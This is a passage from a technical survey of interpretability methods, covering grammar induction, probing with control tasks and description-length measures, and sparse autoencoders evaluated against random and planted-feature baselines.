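Similar scores across networks can be another warning sign. *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (2023) reports MART scores between 41.3 and 42.9 for four networks from the BERT family. These networks may have learned similar grammar, but their scores would also be similar if the parser determined most of the result.

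### Grammars learned from text alone

The same problem arises when there is no trained network to explain. In *grammar induction*, a program tries to learn a grammar from unannotated sentences. Many such programs use a *probabilistic context-free grammar* (PCFG), a list of rules, each with a probability, for dividing phrases into parts. The program looks for the rule probabilities that make the observed sentences as probable as possible, which in minimum description length terms means minimising L(D|H), the length of the data's description given the grammar.

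Two grammars can assign the same probability to every sentence but divide the sentences differently. Suppose T stands for any word. In one grammar, a sentence S is either "T followed by S" or just T. In another, it is either "S followed by T" or just T. If the corresponding rules have the same probabilities, every sentence has the same probability under both grammars. The grammars are also equally long, but the first produces only right-branching trees and the second only left-branching ones.

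No amount of text can distinguish these grammars, just as with equivalent programs, and here their length can't either. But the format of the grammar can determine which one the learner chooses. If every rule has to begin with a word, only the first grammar is allowed, and the learner will classify the language as right-branching.

In *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction*, Park and Kim (2024) proved a more general version of this result for grammars with a single category of word. Real grammars have many categories, which makes exact ties harder to prove, but Park and Kim's experiments suggest the problem remains. When they trained one type of grammar 32 times from different random starting points, they found almost no correlation between how well the grammars fitted the text and how accurate their trees were.

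They also trained grammars while giving extra weight to trees they had chosen in advance. Grammars trained towards right-branching trees reached an F1 of 39.7, while those trained towards left-branching trees reached 8.9. Both fitted the text about equally well, with negative log likelihoods (lower is better) of 116.1 and 116.5. In another comparison, grammars trained towards random trees reached an F1 of 34.9 and those trained towards the output of a good parser reached 65.3, with negative log likelihoods of 113.5 and 113.4. A grammar's fit to the text was therefore almost useless for judging whether its phrases were right.

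Park and Kim identify a further bias in the training objective, which rewards reusing a few highly probable rules because this is an easy way to make sentences probable. As a result, the learned grammars use fewer different rules per sentence than the linguists' trees do, and they favour repetitive trees that keep branching in one direction. *Re-evaluating the Need for Multimodal Signals in Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2022) reports that all the parsers trained in that study produced right-branching grammars, and that those with a stronger right-branching bias tended to score worse, so too much of this bias can lower scores even on English, which it generally suits.

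The form of the rules matters even when a researcher already has the correct trees. *The effect of alternative tree representations on tree bank grammars* explains that a PCFG treats the parts of a tree as more independent than they are, which biases the grammar extracted from annotated trees. In *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*, Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026) kept the PCFG framework but replaced the general-purpose networks that compute the rules' probabilities with a fixed mathematical operation that distinguishes a phrase from its parts. This gave the best results so far in six languages, and the component that scores the rules had 99.94% fewer parameters. The improvement shows that a design choice in the extractor affects which phrases it finds.

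Even without an explicit grammar, results can depend on the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (Kemal and Lieck, 2026) tested whether compression alone would lead a network to merge words into grammatical phrases. The network was trained to compress each short artificial sentence into a single vector by repeatedly merging neighbouring words. With the same data and settings, the share of grammatically valid trees ranged from 1% to 100% depending only on the seed. The best trivial rule for merging words produced valid trees 42% of the time.

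### Separating the model's bias from the data's

When several parsers learn from the same text, a preference they all share may come from the text, while one that only some of them show probably comes from their design. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) summarises a 2023 study in which Ishii and Miyao used this idea. They trained three parsing models on English and Japanese texts, and on versions altered to reduce any overall tendency to branch left or right. If a model still leans one way on the altered texts, the preference must come from the model. Two of the models leaned right, and the third, DIORA, had little bias. Dyer and colleagues criticised the parser that researchers had designed for one of the two right-leaning models.

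Park and Kim measured the overlap between pairs of trained parsers by dividing the number of phrases that both found by the number that either found. Two copies of a model called StructFormer, trained from different random starting points, overlapped by 56%, and two copies of a PCFG overlapped by 47%. A StructFormer and a PCFG overlapped by 39%, so the model's design seems to account for some of the agreement between copies. But two copies of another PCFG overlapped by only 38%, about as much as one of them did with the first PCFG, so the random starting point can matter as much as the design.

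They then trained a new grammar on the combined output of three different types of parser, hoping that the parsers' individual biases would cancel out. A grammar with 30 phrase categories scored 67.4, compared with 51.2 for ordinary training, and its results varied much less between runs. Kemal and Lieck instead combined copies of one model. They kept the one-third of copies that agreed most with one another and trained a final model on their combined trees, which raised the share of valid trees to 93%. Combining copies can remove errors that differ between runs, but not a bias they share. Different types of parser are less likely to share a bias, but they can still share one, as many of these parsers do by learning only binary trees.

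Arps and colleagues examined three newer models that build a syntactic structure while processing a sentence, and trained each on about 100 million tokens of English. Retraining the same model on the same text gave noticeably different structures. For example, the similarity between one model's trees and purely left-branching trees was 16, 30 and 40 points in three training runs.

They also trained the models on artificial languages made of nested brackets, whose correct structure is known. All the models distinguished valid sequences from faulty ones with nearly 100% accuracy when the sequences were no longer than those in training. In the language with 64 types of bracket, one model linked brackets correctly between 72% and 84% of the time, while StructFormer did so 8% of the time. Good performance therefore didn't require the model's visible structure to match the real one. StructFormer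 may have handled the brackets in some other part of its network.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the step-by-step tests of Li and colleagues on the large language models of 2025 and 2026. The reversal test takes a lot of compute because it requires training a new network on reversed text, and even in 2020 this limited Li and colleagues to a small training set. The tests of the parser with random scores need no new network, so anyone who extracts trees from a current model could run them with little compute, including on reversed trees.

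Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026) compared the biases of a network's architecture with those of its training data, though without extracting trees. In *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, they trained GPT-2-style networks on 192 artificial languages that had the same underlying grammar and differed only in word order. The networks predicted text more accurately in languages that branched left.

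The researchers then tested networks trained on 68 natural languages. With 5 megabytes of text per language, the networks did equally well on languages that put the verb before the object, like English, and those that put it after, like Japanese. With a gigabyte, they did clearly better on the first group, which mostly branches right. Arzt and colleagues conclude that the training data can override any preference the architecture has. They suspect that data quality contributes, because the languages with the best resources mostly have English-like word order. The artificial languages also have no meaning, so the preference for left-branching may partly reflect how predictable their words are rather than the architecture.

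These results make it risky to apply the 2020 measurements to current models. Li and colleagues found that GPT-2's hidden representations gave slightly better trees for reversed English, which branches left. This fits the preference that Arzt and colleagues found in artificial languages, but it came from a network trained on little data, and the preference might disappear or reverse with more data.

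## Probing experiments: separating the probe from the representation

Unlike the parsers in the syntax experiments, which never saw an annotated tree, a probe learns from annotated examples. Researchers run text through a network, record the vector of activations for each word (its *representation*), and train the probe, a small model, to predict a label such as the word's part of speech from that vector. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the network may represent parts of speech. But the probe could also have learned the task from its training examples. "Table" is usually a noun, so a probe that can identify the word from its vector and has memorised its label will usually be right, whether or not the network distinguishes nouns from verbs.

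Researchers proposed several corrections between 2019 and 2021 and tested them on older networks such as BERT and ELMo, a language model from 2018, but these corrections still shape how people use probes.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They gave each distinct word a random tag from the usual set of 45 and used the same tag wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. They called this a *control task* and defined

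selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, far fewer units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the largest one does nearly as well on meaningless tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

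Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses this. The probe was only slightly more accurate on the second layer than on an untrained layer placed on top of ELMo's word vectors (96.3%), but its selectivity on the untrained layer was much lower (20.6).

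This reasoning depends on the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption. Its probe, a language model steered by a prompt, scored 74.48% on random tags and was the least selective in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. Accuracy on random tags also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the vectors, which is a property of the representation.

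### Counting the bits a probe needs

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced probe accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the vectors. A good probe compresses the labels, but the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to describe it.

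One method, the variational code, includes the probe's weights in the message, much like L(H) in a two-part code. The *online code* avoids sending them. Alice sends a first block of labels without compression, and she and Bob each train an identical probe on that block. She uses the probe to compress the next block, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total length is

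L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

Suppose Alice sends a label, noun or verb, for each of 16 words, in blocks that end at words 2, 4, 8 and 16. The table compares two invented networks, X and Y, by the probability that a probe assigns to each correct label.

| Words sent | Training words so far | X: probability | X: bits | Y: probability | Y: bits |
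|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 2.95 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 3.32 |
| Total | | | 3.84 | | 10.27 |

Suppose that after training on all 16 words, both probes give every correct label a probability of 0.95. They are then equally accurate, and either could encode the labels in 1.18 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the remaining bits as the description length of the probe, which is 2.66 bits for X and 9.08 for Y, so the labels are easier to learn from X's vectors.

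They applied both codes to ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. These are the results for the online code, in thousands of bits (kilobits):

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / random tags (%) | Code length: real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

With the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the meaningless tags than on the real ones, but it needed far more bits to encode them. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Eight were more accurate on the meaningless tags, but all ten had shorter code lengths for the real ones.

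The first layer has the shorter code for the real part-of-speech tags, but the second has higher selectivity. Any easy route to the labels shortens the code, including recognising the word, which lowers selectivity. These results therefore don't settle which layer represents parts of speech better.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. On another set of part-of-speech data, the online code took 462 kilobits to encode the tags from the word vectors alone, 294 from the first random layer and 192 from the first trained layer. Compared with the word vectors, the random layer saved 62% as much as the trained layer did. Mixing in information from neighbouring words seems to help even when the network hasn't learned how to do it.

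For labelling phrases, the random layer achieved 12% of the saving under the online code, but 53% under the variational code. Voita and Titov emphasise that the two codes give consistent results. Both do show that the trained layer is better, but they give different estimates of how much of the improvement comes from training.

The length of the online code also depends on choices Alice and Bob make in advance, including the probe's form and how it learns. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that this code has no explicit complexity penalty but does depend on the learning algorithm. An algorithm that learns some rules sooner than others favours those rules, much as a prior would.

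### What a perfect probe would find

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that learns it. They defined the goal of probing as estimating the *mutual information* between the labels T and the representation R, which is the number of bits that R reveals about T:

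I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

A probe's average loss in bits can't be lower than H(T|R), apart from sampling error. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For this reason, Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language includes knowing its words.

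Their definition has an awkward consequence. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, computation can't add information about the labels. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

A perfect probe would recover at least as much about parts of speech from the raw sentence as from BERT's vectors, because BERT computes those vectors from the sentence. If BERT gives every sentence different vectors, as it almost certainly does, the probe would recover the same amount from both, since it could in principle work out the sentence from the vectors. Its score would then show how well sentences determine parts of speech, which is a fact about the language and not about BERT.

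To have something to compare, Pimentel and colleagues measured the *gain* over a simpler representation c(R):

gain = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

The vectors for c(R) came from fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. Each estimate used the best of 50 trained probes. In English, 0.39 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained with fastText and 0.23 with multilingual BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits out of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty without any vector. The gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was positive in all eleven but never more than about 12% of the total uncertainty.

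A negative gain should be impossible, because BERT's vector for a word determines which word it is, and the word determines the fastText vector. Yet the estimate for Turkish parts of speech was −0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to limited training data. So in practice their experiment also measured how easily a probe can extract the information, and they called for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

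A formula that Zhu and Rudzicz published in 2020, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes, shows why the probe is so hard to remove:

probe's loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + probe's error

The last term is the extra loss from the probe's imperfect estimate of the label probabilities. If two representations preserve the whole sentence, the other two terms are the same for both, so any difference in loss must come from the probe's error, which depends on the probe and the representation together.

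### The probe as an agent with a prior

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, accepted this dependence and made it explicit. They treated a probe as an agent that starts with a prior over possible rules and updates it on N labelled examples, d_N. The information this agent can extract is

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Each H_θ is the agent's average surprise at the real labels, in bits, first without the representation and then with it. The online code adds up this surprise over the course of learning, whereas Pimentel and Cotterell measure it at each amount of data.

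Unlike ordinary mutual information, this quantity can be negative. Suppose an agent's prior makes it expect two fair, independent coins to match two times out of three. Seeing one coin raises its average surprise at the other from 1 bit to 1.085 bits, so the information is −0.085 bits. With unlimited data, the quantity converges to ordinary mutual information if the prior allows for the true rule. Otherwise, it converges to the most information that the agent's family of rules can extract.

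Pimentel and Cotterell designed their agents to start at zero information and trained them on anything from one example to a full treebank in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. ALBERT, a relative of BERT, made parts of speech easiest to extract in English. In the other three languages, BERT was about as informative as fastText. For grammatical relations in English, BERT and its relatives gave negative information when there was little data, meaning the agent would have done better to guess from label frequencies alone. The information from fastText was positive even then. They attribute this difference to a weak prior, which lets the agent overfit BERT's long vectors. An agent with a stronger prior might have needed less data to benefit from BERT.

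### Choosing the best probe for each representation

One probe may suit some representations better than others. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, therefore let each representation have its own. They scored a representation R by

score(R) = max over P of p(π | R, P), where p(π | R, P) = ∫ p(π | f) p(f | R, P) df

In this formula, π stands for the correct labels, f for the probe's outputs, and P for a type of probe together with a prior over its weights. The integral, called the *model evidence*, is the probability that P assigns to the correct labels before training, averaged over all the outputs such a probe might produce.

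The Bayesian evidence penalises unnecessary flexibility. Suppose ten words must each be labelled as a noun or a verb. A simple probe can produce only four of the 1,024 possible labellings, and a flexible probe can produce all of them. If each probe assigns equal probability to every labelling it can produce, the flexible probe gives the correct one a probability of 1/1,024, which is a code length of 10 bits. The simple probe gives it a probability of 1/4, or 2 bits, if the correct labelling is among its four. If it isn't, the simple probe's evidence is zero and the flexible probe's is higher.

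Immer and colleagues used linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers, and varied how strongly the prior kept the probes' weights small. Across 28 tasks, random vectors never scored higher than trained representations. But this baseline was weaker than the random layers in ELMo, because it consisted of fresh noise for every word and so didn't identify the word. FastText scored higher than BERT for tense and for every word-level property in Turkish, while BERT scored higher for grammatical relations in all the languages. The best probe for the trained representations was usually non-linear on these tasks, so a comparison using only linear probes could have been misleading.

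Choosing the best probe for each representation removes the advantage a representation gets from happening to suit the one probe a researcher picked, as well as the incentive to use an unnecessarily powerful probe. But the researcher still decides which probes are available. In the toy network that computes xor from hidden units for "A or B" and "A and B", a linear probe can compute xor from the hidden units by subtracting the second from the first, but it can't compute xor from the inputs A and B. If the researcher also allows probes that multiply two numbers, a probe can compute xor from the inputs too, as A + B − 2AB. The comparison between the hidden layer and the inputs therefore depends on which probes the researcher allows, even though the network is the same.

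A larger family of probes isn't automatically fairer. If it included a probe with the correct labels built in, every representation would get a perfect score, much as the rigged computer gave an arbitrary string a one-bit program. Taking the maximum also leaves out the bits needed to identify the highest-scoring probe, which matters little for a handful of designs but could matter for a very large family.

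The researcher also chooses which properties to probe for. A high score for tense shows that tense is easy to extract, but not that the network distinguishes verbs by tense rather than by some related property. If the network relies on a distinction that linguists have never named, researchers can't train a probe to find it because they have no labels for it.

### Encoded information that the network may not use

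All these corrections concern what a representation encodes, not what the network uses.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to complete sequences of nested brackets. A probe estimated how deeply nested each position was, and on the harder versions of the task its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Yet deleting the directions the probe found did not reduce the networks' accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Further interventions suggested that depth helps direct this attention, so the results do not establish that the networks encode depth without using it.

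*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a larger model, Qwen3 14B. Probes could often recover a concept's broader category, but the directions involved only weakly influenced the words the model predicted.

### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Control tasks are still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as a basic check. Researchers now adapt the random labels to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it solve a task when patched in. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position.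 All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

MDL probes are still in use. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines them with control tasks to study a time series model, then separately tests whether the encoded information affects the model.

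Much of the concern has moved from the probe's capacity to the data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B, which it did with 100% accuracy. But each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so the probe could equally have been recognising the benchmark. When they removed information about the source, accuracy fell to chance, but this was inevitable because removing the source also removed the label. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model represents types of reasoning. A better test would take each type of reasoning from several benchmarks.

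Other studies compare the probe with a classifier that has no access to the network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a classifier based on short strings of characters from the text, and *Excess Separability* (2026) requires the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing against randomised networks, after a simple probe for the sentiment of film reviews scored above chance on a BERT with entirely random weights.

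Some recent methods have no trained probe, but the researcher's choices can still determine the result. To measure whether a model detects that it is being tested, researchers average its activations on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average for ordinary prompts, and score how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built a direction from each of 36 combinations of wording while keeping the tasks identical. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, changing only the wording of the ordinary prompts could move the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size from −0.82 to +0.94.

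Four models are too few to establish a trend with size. The effect of the wording was not just noise, however, because each combination gave similar slopes on separate halves of the test items. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Noël estimates that unlimited test items would raise the reliability of a comparison based on one wording only from 0.018 to 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1, while averaging over unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

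## Random baselines and planted features: tests of sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts concepts from a network's activations without labels. It chooses them much as a library learner does, by trading accuracy against economy, so the resulting list may depend on how the researcher measures economy as well as on the network. The list may therefore not be the complete inventory of what the network represents that many researchers hoped for.

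For each activation vector x, SAE's *encoder* computes a long list of numbers, z₁ to zₘ, most of which are zero. Its *decoder* has a dictionary of m directions, d₁ to dₘ, and approximates the vector as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction, together with its number, is a *feature*. The standard training objective, as given by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, is to minimise the average of

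‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which plays a role similar to L(D|H) in a two-part code. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. The activations come from the network, but the researcher chooses λ, the size of the dictionary and the rule for activating features. Because an SAE works on activations, its features can be evidence of what the network encodes, but not of what the network uses.

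### Strokes, fragments or whole digits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that researchers should measure economy in bits instead of counting active features. Suppose a sender transmits an activation by listing its active features. If L₀ of the D features in the dictionary are active, and the strength of each takes B bits, the message needs at most about

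L₀(B + log₂ D) bits

because log₂ D bits identify each active feature. One published SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at a time. With B = 7, its message is 1,405 bits long. Sending GPT-2's 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, the dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible input of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. The formula then gives about 2,006 bits. (The paper prints 13,993, which is the result of multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them.) The sparsest description is therefore not the shortest, even though this calculation ignores the cost of sending the enormous dictionary. The comparison slightly favours the published SAE, which captures only 93% of the variance in the activations.

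Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this measure to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. They varied the size of the dictionary and the number of active features, and compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs had wide dictionaries whose features looked like whole digits. SAEs with narrow dictionaries and many active features had features that looked like fragments of digits. The SAE with the shortest description in bits was between these two extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes.

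All these dictionaries reproduce the images equally well, so the choice between strokes, fragments and whole digits depends on what the researcher counts as economical. The SAEs compressed the images themselves, with no other network under study, so the strokes can't be an agent's concepts, even though they seem the most natural answer. DreamCoder's library of polygons and spirals was readable for a similar reason.

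The same paper describes a simpler case, in which an activation can contain A, B, or both. An SAE could have one feature for A and one for B, and add them when both are present. Or it could have three features, for A alone, B alone, and A and B together. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. Suppose A and B are each present 10% of the time, independently of each other. The three-feature dictionary is then better by a count of active features, with an average of 0.19 instead of 0.20. The two-feature dictionary is slightly shorter in bits, at 0.94 per activation compared with 0.95. If A and B occur together 8% of the time instead of 1%, the three-feature dictionary needs only 0.69 bits and is better on both measures. Whether the list of concepts includes "A and B" can therefore depend on how length is measured and how often the two occur together, even when the reconstructions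 are identical.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Researchers often judge features by *automatic interpretability*. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. The same model or another then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the feature's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high automated interpretability score requires a network that has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of the same models. One version replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and another was the model before training. In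 the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models.

Another control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so "dog" had no consistent input. Scores fell to around chance. Networks with random weights had scored well on real text, so the scores depend much more on the text than on training.

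This suggests that the concepts come mainly from the environment, one of the three possible sources. Words recur in text, and even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time. An SAE can then find a feature for the word, and a language model can easily describe it. The extractor contributes too, because it looks for sparse features whatever the input, and the scoring method gives high scores to features that respond to a single word.

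The architecture may also play a part. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and plain noise through a small random network, and found that SAEs could describe the outputs almost equally sparsely in the two cases. Random networks might therefore make their inputs look sparser than they are. This would be a property of the network unrelated to what it has learned, like the left-to-right attention that biased the parse trees from GPT-2.

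The trained and random models differed in a way that the average scores didn't capture. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract. In the random models, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks. They also discuss a contrary result from chess, where Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The results may differ because concepts in language tend to be sparse, so the text alone can produce interpretable features, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork needn't be rare.

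### Planted features

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to compare with an SAE's dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave each SAE a dictionary of 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the way the activations were made.

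They tested four designs, first with all planted features equally common and then with some far more common than others. The table shows the share of planted features each design recovered.

| Design | How it limits active features | Equal rates | Uneven rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the k strongest for each activation | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest across a batch, for an average of k | Almost none | 7–9% |
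| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones | Almost none | 7–9% |

At equal rates, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK did so even though it closely matched only three of the 3,200 planted features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features.

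Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stronger *inductive bias*, meaning that its rules leave less room for alternative solutions. TopK assumes that every activation has the same number of active features, which is only approximately true of these data, where the number has a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK failed even though it allows the number to vary and so describes the data more accurately.

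When the planted features appeared at uneven rates, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost only the most common features. The rarest appeared about once in 300,000 activations, so leaving them out barely increased the average error. Library learning tends to miss rare fragments in a similar way.

The recovery rate depends heavily on the test. In a smaller experiment, Heap and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs recovered planted features almost perfectly if the dictionary was large enough and λ was neither too high nor too low. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test, in which some features tend to occur together and others are special cases of broader ones. They call it a "controlled lower-bound test" because an SAE design that fails on data made entirely of sparse directions is unlikely to succeed on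 a real network. One design they tested reduced its reconstruction error by exploiting interference between the planted features without learning the features themselves.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while restricting what the SAEs could learn. In the *frozen decoder* baseline, the dictionary's directions stay fixed at random values. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at least 0.8. In the *frozen encoder*, the directions that determine when each feature responds stay fixed at random values, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the dictionary.

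The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On causal editing, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. This test swaps feature values between two inputs to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. On sparse probing, which measures how well a single feature detects a concept, the partly random SAEs scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

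These figures come from whichever baseline did best on each test. The results for one design, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B model give a fuller picture:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

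No baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure. Across two designs and three layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with baselines, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

The soft-frozen decoder, which produced the strongest editing score, is also less random than it sounds, because it can still learn a good deal. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a cosine similarity of typically about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can still turn far enough to reach 0.6 with that feature. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with a new feature, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so very rough matches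 seem to be enough for these tests.

Chanin's (2026) audit of the tests, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, supports this interpretation. Chanin scored 35 SAEs on planted data. Nearly all were over 99% accurate at detecting a single planted feature, although the average similarity between their features and the planted ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On another common test, which measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier, a dictionary of the exact planted features scored lower than 11 of the trained SAEs. Even so, Chanin found that sparse probing tracked the planted features better than the other tests did.

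Like the random scores for parsers, the random parts undermine SAEs' scores as evidence of correct features, but they don't show that trained SAEs have the wrong ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### What each design assumes

The differences between designs in the planted test have a geometric explanation. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rule for switching features on determines the shape of the region in which a feature can be active. A feature can correspond to one concept only if the activations for that concept fit a region of this shape.

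| Design | Region where a feature is active | What it assumes | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others | Concepts that need a curved or closed boundary |
| TopK | Pyramids spreading out from the origin | Concepts differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions | Concepts with more dimensions than k allows |

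ReLU, the simplest rule, sets negative values to zero. To test the assumption of flat boundaries, Hindupur and colleagues made clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. Some clusters were so close to the origin that no straight line could separate them from the rest. The researchers scored each feature by F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 for a cluster that a line could separate, but at most 0.5 for one that no line could separate.

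A second experiment used five clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of features for all of them, and explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted better because they can use more features for some concepts than for others.

TopK did best when Korznikov and colleagues planted about 20 directions in every activation, and poorly when Hindupur and colleagues planted concepts of very different sizes. A strong prior like TopK's helps when it matches the structure in the data, because it rules out wrong answers that fit equally well, but it can rule out the right answer when it doesn't match. With planted data, the researcher knows whether the prior matches. On real activations, TopK's advantage disappeared, and partly random versions of it stayed competitive with the trained one. Korznikov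 and colleagues conclude that its earlier success was an artefact of the simplified test.

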